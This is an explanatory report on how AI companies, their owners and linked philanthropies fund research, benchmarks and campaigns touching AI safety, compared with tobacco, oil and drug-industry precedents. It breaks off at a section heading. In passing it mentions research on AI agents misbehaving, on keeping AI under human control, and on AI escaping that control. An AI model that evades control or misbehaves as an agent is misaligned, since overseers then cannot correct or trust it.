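# Do AI companies fund research that shapes how the public sees AI safety?

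## The question and how AI funding becomes known

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), their owners and foundations with ties to them pay for university research, tests of AI models, think tanks and political campaigns. Much of this work concerns how dangerous AI is or appears to be. Some critics compare it to the science that tobacco and oil companies once funded, drawing on agnotology, the study of how people create ignorance and doubt, sometimes deliberately. Other critics point to donors on the opposite side, who have stakes in AI companies and pay for warnings that AI may one day escape human control.

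The question of whether AI companies fund research that shapes how the public sees AI safety contains three claims: that companies funded the research, that the money changed what the research says, and that the research changed what the public believes. A plain yes is therefore easy to defend but tells the reader very little. A grant announcement can settle the first claim, and people who hear of it tend to assume the other two. A plain no is no more useful, because public records miss most company funding of research, and someone who finds no payment may only have looked in the wrong place.

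### From money to belief

Several things have to happen before a payment changes public opinion. A funder chooses recipients, who choose their questions and methods. Somebody then publishes the results or withholds them. Reporters, officials and other researchers pick up a few of the published results, and members of the public may revise their view of AI in response. Any of these steps can fail, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

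A contract or grant record is enough to show who received the money, but showing that the funder was selective requires more evidence, ideally a list of rejected applicants.

Showing that money altered questions or methods requires comparing funded researchers with similar unfunded ones, or the same researchers before and after the grant. Even if there is a clear difference, the money may have influenced the researchers, or the company may have funded people whose honest methods already suited its interests. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for judging the researchers, but less for the public, who end up with a skewed body of research either way.

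Suppression is harder to show, since the evidence is a study that no outsider has seen. Medicine partly solves this problem by having researchers enter clinical trials in a public registry, so that others can count the trials that are never published. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that journals do not typically ask this of technology research. Attention is easier to measure, because anyone can count signs of it such as citations, news stories and mentions in policy documents. These counts still need to be compared with those for independent work, because company research may attract attention for the good reason that it uses data nobody else has. Finding out whether research changes what the public believes requires surveys or experiments, preferably experiments in which some people see the research and others do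 not.

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of hard mathematics problems used to score AI models. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and that it became public only on the day OpenAI announced how its o3 model had performed. The payment is certain, and so is the access, which is a troubling term of the deal. The secrecy also gives good grounds for suspicion, but none of this shows whether another sponsor would have produced a different benchmark, whether the access raised o3's score, or whether anyone outside the field thought differently about AI as a result.

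Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) are similarly cautious in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, a study of papers on language technology. They define a conflict of interest as a loyalty or benefit that tends to make a person's judgment less reliable than usual, whether or not the person acts on it.

### Where a company can influence research

The 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues (two biologists, a philosopher of science and an information scientist) gives the fullest list of routes, almost none of which involve fraud.

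Companies can influence research by choosing which scientists to fund. In what the paper and earlier philosophers of science call industrial selection, a company funds those in a varied pool of scientists whose approach tends to suit it, then leaves them alone, so no one has to change their opinion. Grants lead to papers, papers lead to promotion, and the favoured scientists later become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else.

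Companies can also exert influence through the questions they fund. Distraction research is sound work that a company funds because it points to a cause of harm other than the product. The paper's standard example is Coca-Cola's funding of studies on sedentary lifestyles and obesity. The paper argues that the equivalent for technology companies is research on how users behave, which draws attention away from how the company designed the product.

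A company can also shape results through its choice of methods, a problem the paper calls design bias. One example involves the p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, but Meta's researchers accepted anything below 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. In a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, the p-value rose to 0.076 and the team treated the result as not significant, though it would have met the earlier study's threshold. The comparison is perhaps a little unfair, because the studies are 14 years apart and correcting for many tests is good practice. It shows how much latitude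 researchers have, but it is little evidence of anyone's intentions.

When deciding what to publish, a company can withhold an inconvenient internal study or release only the flattering ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a paper by Facebook employees on a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech, and say they know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, though Facebook has presumably tried some.

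The remaining routes of influence involve no grant, so tracking funding alone will miss them. A company can cut off the data that independent researchers depend on, as X did when it told some of them to delete what they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. It can also share data with selected researchers on its own terms. In the election collaboration, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the independent observer called the result "independence by permission".

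The paper argues from examples, most of them from social media, and does not estimate how often any of this happens. It also does not call for strict separation between companies and universities, since collaboration can give researchers data they could not get otherwise. AI differs from social media in at least one way that favours outsiders, because anyone can question a commercial AI model for a small fee. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports spending about $70 on model access, which a Swiss public research grant covered. Such access helps outsiders study how a released model behaves, but it does not help much with studying a company's training data, unreleased models or internal tests.

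### Four kinds of money

Some sources of funding for AI research are more closely tied to AI companies than others, and they are easy to confuse. The closest is support from an AI company itself, which can be cash, computing credits or access to models. OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath is an example.

Owners' money comes from founders, executives or investors, either personally or through their firms. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given to Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates who favour light AI regulation. The gift came from Brockman, not OpenAI, although their interests overlap heavily.

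A less direct source is linked philanthropy, meaning foundations and donor funds whose wealth or leadership has a tie to an AI company. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. Redwood later investigated misbehaving agents at OpenAI. Stan also reported that the next wave of such giving depended on two AI companies' stock-market listings. It is not obvious which way a recipient would be biased by money that pays for scrutiny of one AI company and grows when AI companies do well.

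Unconnected money, such as grants from public research councils or from foundations whose wealth comes from elsewhere, has no such tie. Grants from Templeton World Charities and the Knight Foundation supported the 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues. This kind of money is scarce. The paper compares the $43.8 billion that Meta reported spending on research and development in 2024 with the $267 million in US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's spending surely goes on building products, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but even one per cent of that spending would be $438 million in a single year, more than the four-year federal total.

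### What "safety" covers

AI "safety" covers both harms that people already report, such as chatbots that endanger children, lost jobs and security breaches, and catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. A funder can stress one and play down the other. For example, a company might warn about superintelligence in ten years' time while funding studies that find its chatbot harmless to teenagers, or sponsor child-safety research while dismissing talk of catastrophe as science fiction. Asking whether a company plays down "AI risk" therefore makes little sense without specifying the risk.

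The ambiguity affects critics as well as funders. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) applies the 2025 framework, on which Bak-Coleman was also lead author, to the nonprofits that test AI models. It traces how people move between these nonprofits, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety. The head of one nonprofit, Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Readers can check career histories like this one. The post also refers to "crank claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity", but that is a view about catastrophic risk, not evidence about funding, and readers can reject it while accepting the career histories.

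### How the money comes to light

Most of what outsiders know about AI funding comes from disclosure rules written for other purposes, and each set of rules has gaps.

Scientific journals require authors to declare recent competing interests, going back three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). An author whose grant from an AI company ended four and a half years ago would normally have to declare it in *Science* but could leave it out in *Nature*. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, also asks for older ties if a reader could reasonably think they influenced the work. Its policy page, *Competing Interests*, sets no minimum sum and suggests declaring anything that would embarrass the author if it came out later. The policy makes authors responsible for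 the accuracy of their statements, so an author who considers a tie irrelevant can omit it.

Much AI research appears at conferences rather than in journals, and conference rules vary. The rule at NeurIPS, one of the largest, is in some ways stricter than the journals'. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* covers the previous 36 months and includes donated hardware and cloud computing as well as cash. But authors add the statement only after NeurIPS has accepted the paper, so it cannot affect that decision. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, did not require a funding statement when Bosten and Kleinberg checked in early 2025. They found at least one author with a company affiliation on 27.65% of 58,687 papers since 2000, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Readers can see these affiliations on the paper, but they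 might not be able to see that a professor had a grant from the same company.

Authors can also disclose much more than the rules require. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a paper under the conflict-of-interest policy of the research organisation RAND, discloses that three authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and that several of the recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on openness, declares its authors' industry ties and also those of the Stanford centre that hosts it, which personal statements usually leave out.

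The critics' own papers show how much disclosure depends on authors' judgment. In January 2026, Bak-Coleman and colleagues listed a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018, conference lodging paid for by Google and Meta, and Microsoft funding and computing credits for the university centre where two of them work. Three months earlier, the same four people had published their framework paper on industry influence with a declaration that mentioned only consulting for the United Nations. Nothing suggests concealment, since they published the longer list themselves. But someone who read only the earlier paper would not have known about the Microsoft credits and would have classed the authors' funding as unconnected to AI companies.

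**Tax filings.** Most US nonprofits file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and report donors on an attachment called Schedule B. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) explain who may see it. The public can read the donor lists of private foundations and political organisations. Ordinary charities, which include most research nonprofits and think tanks, must give the IRS the names of large donors, but the public sees only the amounts. Other nonprofits, including the "dark-money" groups that campaign on issues without naming their backers, do not have to give the IRS donors' names unless it asks.

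Under the instructions for Schedule B, a charity with broad public support lists only donors who gave more than 2% of its contributions, so one that raises $50 million a year can omit a gift of $900,000. Fees for services don't count as contributions, so if an AI company pays a nonprofit to test a model, the payment doesn't belong on Schedule B.

The returns are also slow to appear. A nonprofit that keeps its books by calendar year must file by 15 May of the following year and can get an automatic six-month extension, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. A gift from January 2025 might not show up until mid-November 2026, about 22 months later.

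**Election and lobbying filings.** Super PACs, US political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money does not necessarily appear in these reports. A donor can, for example, route a payment through a newly created company.

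Lobbying reports come out every quarter, so they are much more current than tax returns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) counts research as lobbying activity only if its purpose, at the time it is done, is to support contact with officials. A study that a company funds to shift the general debate doesn't count. An organisation with its own lobbyists does not have to register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying. An association that lobbies does not have to list a company as an affiliate if the company only donates or pays dues, which the guidance calls a passive role.

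AI and technology companies often publicise their grants because it makes them look good. They choose what to announce and when, and rarely publish the contract. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its open awards and fellowships, but left out informal direct grants. They then searched a large index of scholarly papers and found only 472 by independent academics that acknowledged Meta or Facebook funding. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, because one counts people and the other counts papers. A thousand grant recipients would normally write many more than 472 papers, though some would have nothing to do with the grant.

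The most revealing material tends to come out against a company's wishes, through leaks, lawsuits and reporting. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. Later, four Meta staff members gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had suppressed research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal correspondence, which often records why it paid for a study, something no filing requires. Reporters sometimes uncover conflicts of interest before they are acknowledged. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, described close ties between members of a United Nations panel on AI and donors who had financed the companies the panel was assessing. The UN acknowledged conflicts only after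 the investigation. Because these disclosures depend on who happens to leak, sue or investigate, a company with loyal staff and no court cases can look cleaner than a rival whose files have become public, regardless of what each paid for.

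## What tobacco, oil and drug companies did to research

Some people claim that AI companies copy the tobacco industry, which paid scientists to spread doubt and also used several methods that are harder to spot. Lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to hand over files that explain why they did this. Drug companies and independent researchers often test the same medicines, so outsiders can measure how far their results differ. The evidence on oil companies looks more like the tobacco evidence, though courts have tested much less of it.

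### How tobacco companies kept the question open

In mid-December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the industry's existence, according to PBS's *A Council of War*, which dates the meeting to 15 December. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to 14 December and names Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, as the organiser. The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024).

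Hill & Knowlton also wanted an understanding that no company would advertise its brand as safer than the others or, in the words of one planning document, "less likely to cause you-know-what". Without one, a company with a milder cigarette would have had a good reason to publicise the dangers of its competitors' cigarettes.

On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement, in newspapers across the country. In it they said that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that the authorities disagreed about what did. They also promised to pay for disinterested research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee for them.

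Outsiders know what the tobacco companies intended largely because the US government sued them in 1999 under a civil racketeering law. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Kessler (2006) ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had set out to defraud smokers in most, but not all, of the ways the government alleged. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) later summed up the outcome as more than 4,000 findings of fact and "overwhelming evidence" of an illegal enterprise.

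The court found that the industry funded two kinds of research. One was general science. According to Tobacco Tactics, Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, in 1963 called most of the committee's research "diffuse and of a broad, basic nature" and said it was not designed to test the case against cigarettes. Much of this work may have been good, but it could go on for decades without answering the question smokers cared about. The other kind was "special projects" directed by the companies' lawyers, who chose work likely to favour the industry. According to a 1970 Philip Morris memo, the company was interested in evidence against the claim that smoking caused disease.

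For more than forty years, the tobacco industry's policy was to call for more research, and it used the research it had already funded to argue that the health questions were still open. In 1968 the Tobacco Institute, the companies' publicity and lobbying body, published a pamphlet saying that the industry had supported over 300 independent health studies and that nobody yet knew whether cigarettes caused disease. By the end of 1974 more than a million copies were in print. A 1972 press release said that the industry had committed $40 million and that the critical questions still had no answers. Most of the research had not been aimed at answering those questions, but a reader would naturally conclude that they must be very hard.

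A senior Philip Morris executive said privately that smokers would have "a psychological crutch" for continuing to smoke if they believed that the evidence was contradictory and that scientists needed to do more work. The companies therefore only had to keep the scientific argument going, even if they never won it.

### What the companies knew and what they published

None of this would have been fraud if the companies had believed what they said. In the 1950s, they had some reason to believe it. Kessler accepted that scientists had reached no consensus before the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health doctor, reported on smoking in January 1964.

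The tobacco companies' own scientists recognized the evidence of harm long before the companies acknowledged it publicly. In 1956 researchers at R.J. Reynolds isolated benzpyrene, which they called "highly carcinogenic", from cigarette smoke. The following year the industry's research committee told the press that scientists had not isolated it. The committee's staff may not have seen the Reynolds report, but Reynolds was one of the companies behind the committee and did not correct the statement. By 1962 an internal Reynolds report described the evidence against cigarettes as overwhelming and the contrary evidence as scant. After the Surgeon General's report, Philip Morris privately admitted there was little basis for disputing it. The industry disputed it anyway, and in 1984 Reynolds was still telling the public that the link between smoking and disease was an open controversy.

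Research on passive smoking, or breathing other people's smoke, shows how a company can control what reaches the public. In 1970 Philip Morris bought INBIFO, a German laboratory. Philip Morris's chief executive had written that contract work in Europe carried little risk of "unattractive repercussions in this country". In 1982 scientists at INBIFO exposed rats to the smoke that drifts off a burning cigarette. They found that it took three times as much of the smoke that smokers inhale to produce the same toxic effect. A 1994 status report listed 106 of the company's studies on passive smoking. Philip Morris had published four of them, and the court found that these were the few whose results suited the industry.

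Meanwhile, the Tobacco Institute was advertising the industry's openness, telling magazine readers in 1982 that it encouraged the researchers it funded to publish whatever they found. This may have been technically true, since the promise covered outside scientists and the German laboratory belonged to Philip Morris. A company can let the university researchers it funds publish freely and still keep its own most important findings to itself.

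### Paying for research on other causes

The tobacco industry also paid for distraction research, which pointed to causes of illness other than smoking. In *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?*, the philosopher Callender repeats the historian Robert Proctor's example of the Council for Tobacco Research, which funded studies of carpet fumes, radon, workplace exposures and inherited risk. These factors can cause illness, so the studies could be accurate and useful and still give readers the impression that smoking was just one of many possible causes.

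Childhood asthma is the better-documented case. In the 1990s Philip Morris collected studies to use as talking points against the claim that smoke at home harms children. The studies attributed children's breathing problems to damp housing, infections caught at home or in daycare, heredity and cooking with gas. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which the tobacco industry funded, then paid for similar research, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, a study of the industry's internal documents. A draft paper for a 1997 workshop listed the center's reasons for funding asthma projects, including that asthma could kill and was becoming more common, especially in inner cities.

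These are excellent reasons in themselves to fund asthma research, and a public health agency might have written the same list. The programme's purpose becomes clear from the rest of the file, which shows who was paying and how Philip Morris was already using such findings. Distraction research is therefore very hard to identify from the published papers alone. It is also easy to allege unfairly, because almost any study of one cause takes some attention away from another.

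### Oil companies and the tobacco strategy

In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, wrote a memo describing a programme to undercut the prevailing scientific view of climate change, partly by paying for research contracts that would introduce uncertainty. Callender treats the memo as evidence that the oil industry adopted the tobacco industry's strategy, and notes that US congressional hearings in 2024 uncovered much more. The memo is strong evidence of intent, but by itself it doesn't show how many contracts followed or what the researchers found.

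Callender also describes how fossil fuel companies secretly pay for policy papers that recommend natural gas, then present those papers to officials as independent support. Nobody submits these papers to scientific journals, so they don't go through peer review, in which other experts check a paper before a journal accepts it.

When Callender was writing, no court had found the oil companies guilty of a conspiracy, though they faced a growing number of lawsuits. Many of the documents are public, but no court has yet heard both sides and ruled on what the documents mean, as Kessler did for tobacco.

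### Measuring the funding effect in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation known for systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

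Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 40 of every 100 independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 51 of every 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and about 54 would reach favourable conclusions. These effects are moderate, and sponsorship does not guarantee a favourable answer. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The estimate for harmful side effects, from four papers, was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

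Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and independent studies on most of the usual checks for bias. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, so it helps to read a sponsored trial's numbers before its summary.

Company-funded trials could come out well without any bias if companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they have reason to think effective. A company could also choose a weak rival drug for the comparison. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) found signs of both and removed their effects by using the fact that different sponsors often test exactly the same drugs against each other.

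The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for a series of trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, so Oostrom assembled all the available blinded trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics covered by two large reviews and made the same kind of comparison across them.

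Oostrom found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same alternatives without the manufacturer. The manufacturer's involvement also raised the drug's chance of being the most effective in the trial from 39% to 67%. Sponsors' choices of patients, doses and trial lengths explained very little of the difference.

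Most of the gap came from selective publication. Trials were more likely to be published when the manufacturer's drug did well, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added the unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed in those years too, including attitudes to openness. Still, the result is encouraging, because a good part of the bias seems to come from selective publication, which a fairly simple rule can reduce. Journals can apply that rule without deciding which scientists are honest.

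### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

Some bias would remain even if every researcher published everything. In the 1970s and 1980s, heart specialists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so many doctors expected the drugs to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was wary and judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which takes years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the irregular beats went away, which takes days or weeks and costs much less.

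*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drug companies responded to this disagreement by funding researchers who used the quick measure. The companies also convened a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. With more money, the researchers they funded published more, and some later wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their measure gradually became the normal one, even among scientists without company funding. Winkle lost his contracts after he found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously.

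In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs made patients more likely to die. One estimate is that their use killed at least tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth's views on method did not change when the companies began to pay, and some of the company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner use this history as their main example of industrial selection.

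Suppose scientists publish 100 papers on whether a product is harmful. Fifty use a method that finds harm 80% of the time, and fifty use one that finds it 20% of the time. The first group produces 40 papers reporting harm and the second produces 10, so half of all the papers report harm. If a company then doubles the second group's output, that group produces 20 papers reporting harm instead of 10. The overall share reporting harm falls to 60 out of 150, or 40%, although nobody altered a result.

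The effect can grow as older researchers retire. Suppose the next 100 researchers learn their methods in proportion to the published papers, so a third use the first method and two thirds use the second. If each would normally write one paper, and the company again doubles the second group's output, the share of papers reporting harm falls to 32%.

| | Papers using the first method | Papers using the second method | Share of all papers reporting harm |
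|---|---|---|---|
| No company funding | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Funding doubles the second group's output | 50 | 100 | 40% |
| Next generation, with the same funding | 33 | 133 | 32% |

A careful reader could undo the damage by sorting the papers by method, since each method still finds harm just as often as before. But sorting only helps readers who know that the methods differ and have some idea which is better. With the heart drugs, it took a very large trial to settle the matter.

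Holman and Bruner built a fuller version of this as a computer simulation. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. They run experiments on whichever they think is better, share their data and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their methods differ, so the worse treatment looks better to some of them than it is. A company funds extra experiments by researchers whose methods make its product look better by more than a set margin, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of the most productive researchers. Funding does not change what researchers believe about their own data, but even a small amount of company money made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment. When all the researchers started with the same method, the company could not select among them, and its money made no difference.

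In the simulation, an independent public agency also made things worse when it gave grants to the most productive researchers, because company money had helped make them productive. The agency did better when it ignored any work that a company had paid for. A simulation can only show that this could happen, and the size of the effect depends on the numbers Holman and Bruner chose. The heart-drug history shows something like it happening once, with terrible results, but neither source shows how common it is.

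Industrial selection bears on a long argument about whether universities should take money from tobacco or oil companies. The American Association of University Professors has long held that researchers may accept industry money as long as academics keep control of their work. In 2007 a council of the University of California's faculty senate rejected a ban on tobacco funding by 43 votes to 4, citing academic freedom. Callender replies that this control doesn't protect against selection, because a field can drift towards the sponsor even when every funded professor is free. This seems right, but it also applies to any other funder with a preferred answer, including a well-meaning charity, and a ban on oil money would not stop those funders from selecting researchers in the same way.

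### Six tests

The tobacco, oil and drug cases suggest six things to look for when an industry pays for research on its own products.

1. Private knowledge that contradicts the company's public claims. This is the strongest evidence of deception, and in the tobacco case only internal documents could prove it. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* credits litigation and whistleblowers with bringing the documents out. The wait was long. Researchers published the first study based on the industry's internal files in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, which was 42 years after the Plaza Hotel meeting. Kessler's ruling then required the companies to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years, as Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006) records.

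2. Selection of friendly researchers. Outsiders can sometimes trace this from published work, as Holman and Bruner did by comparing Morganroth's papers from before and after the company funding. Proving that lawyers had picked tobacco's special projects for their likely results took internal documents and a trial.

3. Control over publication. Litigation exposed the four published studies out of 106 at Philip Morris. In medicine, researchers found many of the missing drug trials without suing anyone, by searching trial registries and regulators' files and by making freedom-of-information requests.

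4. Concealment of the sponsor. Tobacco is a less straightforward example than its reputation suggests. The companies announced their research committee in newspapers across the country, and for its first years it had "Tobacco Industry" in its name. What they hid was the lawyers' role and the real purpose of the research, and only internal documents proved either. The policy papers on natural gas are closer to plain concealment, if Callender's account of them is correct.

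5. A measured difference in findings. This test needs no secret documents, only enough comparable studies, which is why the best evidence comes from drugs. A difference does not prove that anyone behaved badly. In the invented example above, the company-funded group finds harm 20% of the time and the other group 80%, and every researcher in both is honest.

6. A measured effect on belief. The evidence here is much the weakest. The tobacco findings include plenty about reach, such as the million pamphlets and a 1982 advertising campaign meant to reach eight in ten Americans aged 25 or over. They also show what the executives hoped smokers would think. But neither reach nor hope tells anyone how many people changed their minds. For drugs, Oostrom made a rough calculation that if everyone properly discounted sponsored results, regulators would approve 10% fewer psychiatric drugs and doctors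 would write 8 to 18% fewer prescriptions for them. That assumes doctors and regulators don't already allow for who paid, and there is some evidence that doctors do.

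## Grants to universities and academics

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies' university grants comes from the companies' own announcements and calls for proposals, whereas lawsuits made the tobacco companies' files public. The AI companies' documents usually list the total funding and the topics, but less often who picks the projects.

Companies pay for a fairly small part of academic AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded 9% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2022, up from 0.6% in 1998, and that public and nonprofit funders were still the main source of funding. Company money can matter more in a small field such as AI safety, where a single programme may pay for dozens of projects.

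### Cash, credits and access

In March 2025 OpenAI committed $50 million to NextGenAI, a group of 15 institutions that includes Harvard, MIT, Oxford and the Boston Public Library. Most of the funded work is not safety research. The projects in OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) include diagnosing rare diseases, digitising old texts and teaching students to use AI. The $50 million combines grants, computing and access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not say how much of each, which matters because a dollar of credits probably costs an AI company less than a dollar, and recipients can spend it only on that company's product.

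OpenAI has since paid for safety research more directly. In early 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that runs the fund, puts the total at £27 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so OpenAI's share is about a fifth. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were already backers. Microsoft joined alongside OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the institute published a figure only for OpenAI.

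OpenAI's newest programme concerns harms that people already report. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million for studies of how AI affects people aged 13 to 17.

Anthropic mostly supports individuals. Its Fellows work on a safety project with an Anthropic mentor, and Anthropic pays them $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over a four-month fellowship, that comes to roughly $65,000 for the person and $60,000 for computing. Anthropic also gives outside safety researchers free credits, which don't cover unreleased models. For general science, it offers up to $20,000 in credits, according to UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). Scientists who accept these credits must take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may publish the anonymised findings.

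Google gives more cash. In 2025 it supported 56 projects by 84 researchers, including some projects on safety, privacy and security. One category, Google Research's *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security*, had a limit of $100,000. In June 2026 Google's AI laboratory joined four other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on what could go wrong when very large numbers of AI agents interact (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Academics and independent researchers can apply, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

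Winners of Amazon's research awards get on average no more than $70,000 in cash and $50,000 in credits, according to Granted AI, a grants directory that repeats Amazon's 2026 call for proposals. Granted AI also reports that Amazon has a $110 million credit programme for research and teaching on its own AI chip.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has made a much larger pledge of $250 million in computing for safety research in the UK. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reported that Imperial College London is one of the recipients and that the college gave no details of the projects that would benefit. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) adds that NVIDIA plans to invest in five British startups. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller AI company, offers credits for its own model-training service in *Announcing Safety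 Research Grants* (2026).

Meta's giving is hard to separate from that of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Marketplace's *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities?* (2024) reports on a database by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. The group found that Meta and Zuckerberg had given universities hundreds of millions of dollars in five years. Some of this came from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy linked to Zuckerberg.

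| Funder and recipient | Amount and form | Date | Subject | Selection and published terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 15 NextGenAI institutions | $50 million in cash, computing and model access | March 2025 | Mostly general research and education | OpenAI published no selection or publication rules |
| UK AI Security Institute: OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million in cash | Early 2026 | Safety | The institute's reviewers and a moderation board assess projects |
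| UK government: Microsoft's support for the Alignment Project | No published figure | Early 2026 | Safety | Same process |
| OpenAI: researchers studying teenagers | $5 million in cash, up to $1 million each | September 2026 | Safety | OpenAI's experts and advisers choose; publication is optional |
| Anthropic: individual Fellows | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | 2026 | Safety | Projects must fit Anthropic's priorities and aim at a public result |
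| Google Research: academics | Up to $100,000 each in cash | 2025 | Safety, privacy and security | Unrestricted gifts |
| Google DeepMind and four partners: researchers worldwide | Up to $10 million | June 2026 | Safety | Joint call, with grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million |
| Granted AI: Amazon's awards to academics | On average, up to $70,000 in cash and $50,000 in credits | Spring 2026 | General, with some security | Unrestricted gifts |
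| Carrillo: NVIDIA's pledge to UK laboratories | $250 million in computing over five years | October 2026 | Safety | Imperial gave no project details |
| Thinking Machines Lab: safety researchers | Up to $50,000 each in credits | August 2026 | Safety of openly released models | Open call with suggested topics |
| Marketplace: Meta's and Zuckerberg's gifts to universities | Hundreds of millions of dollars, partly in equipment | Five years to about 2023 | AI, health and education | The total mixes company money and philanthropy |

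The totals are not comparable because NVIDIA's $250 million is the value assigned to computing, while OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is money that researchers can spend on salaries.

### What the funders promise

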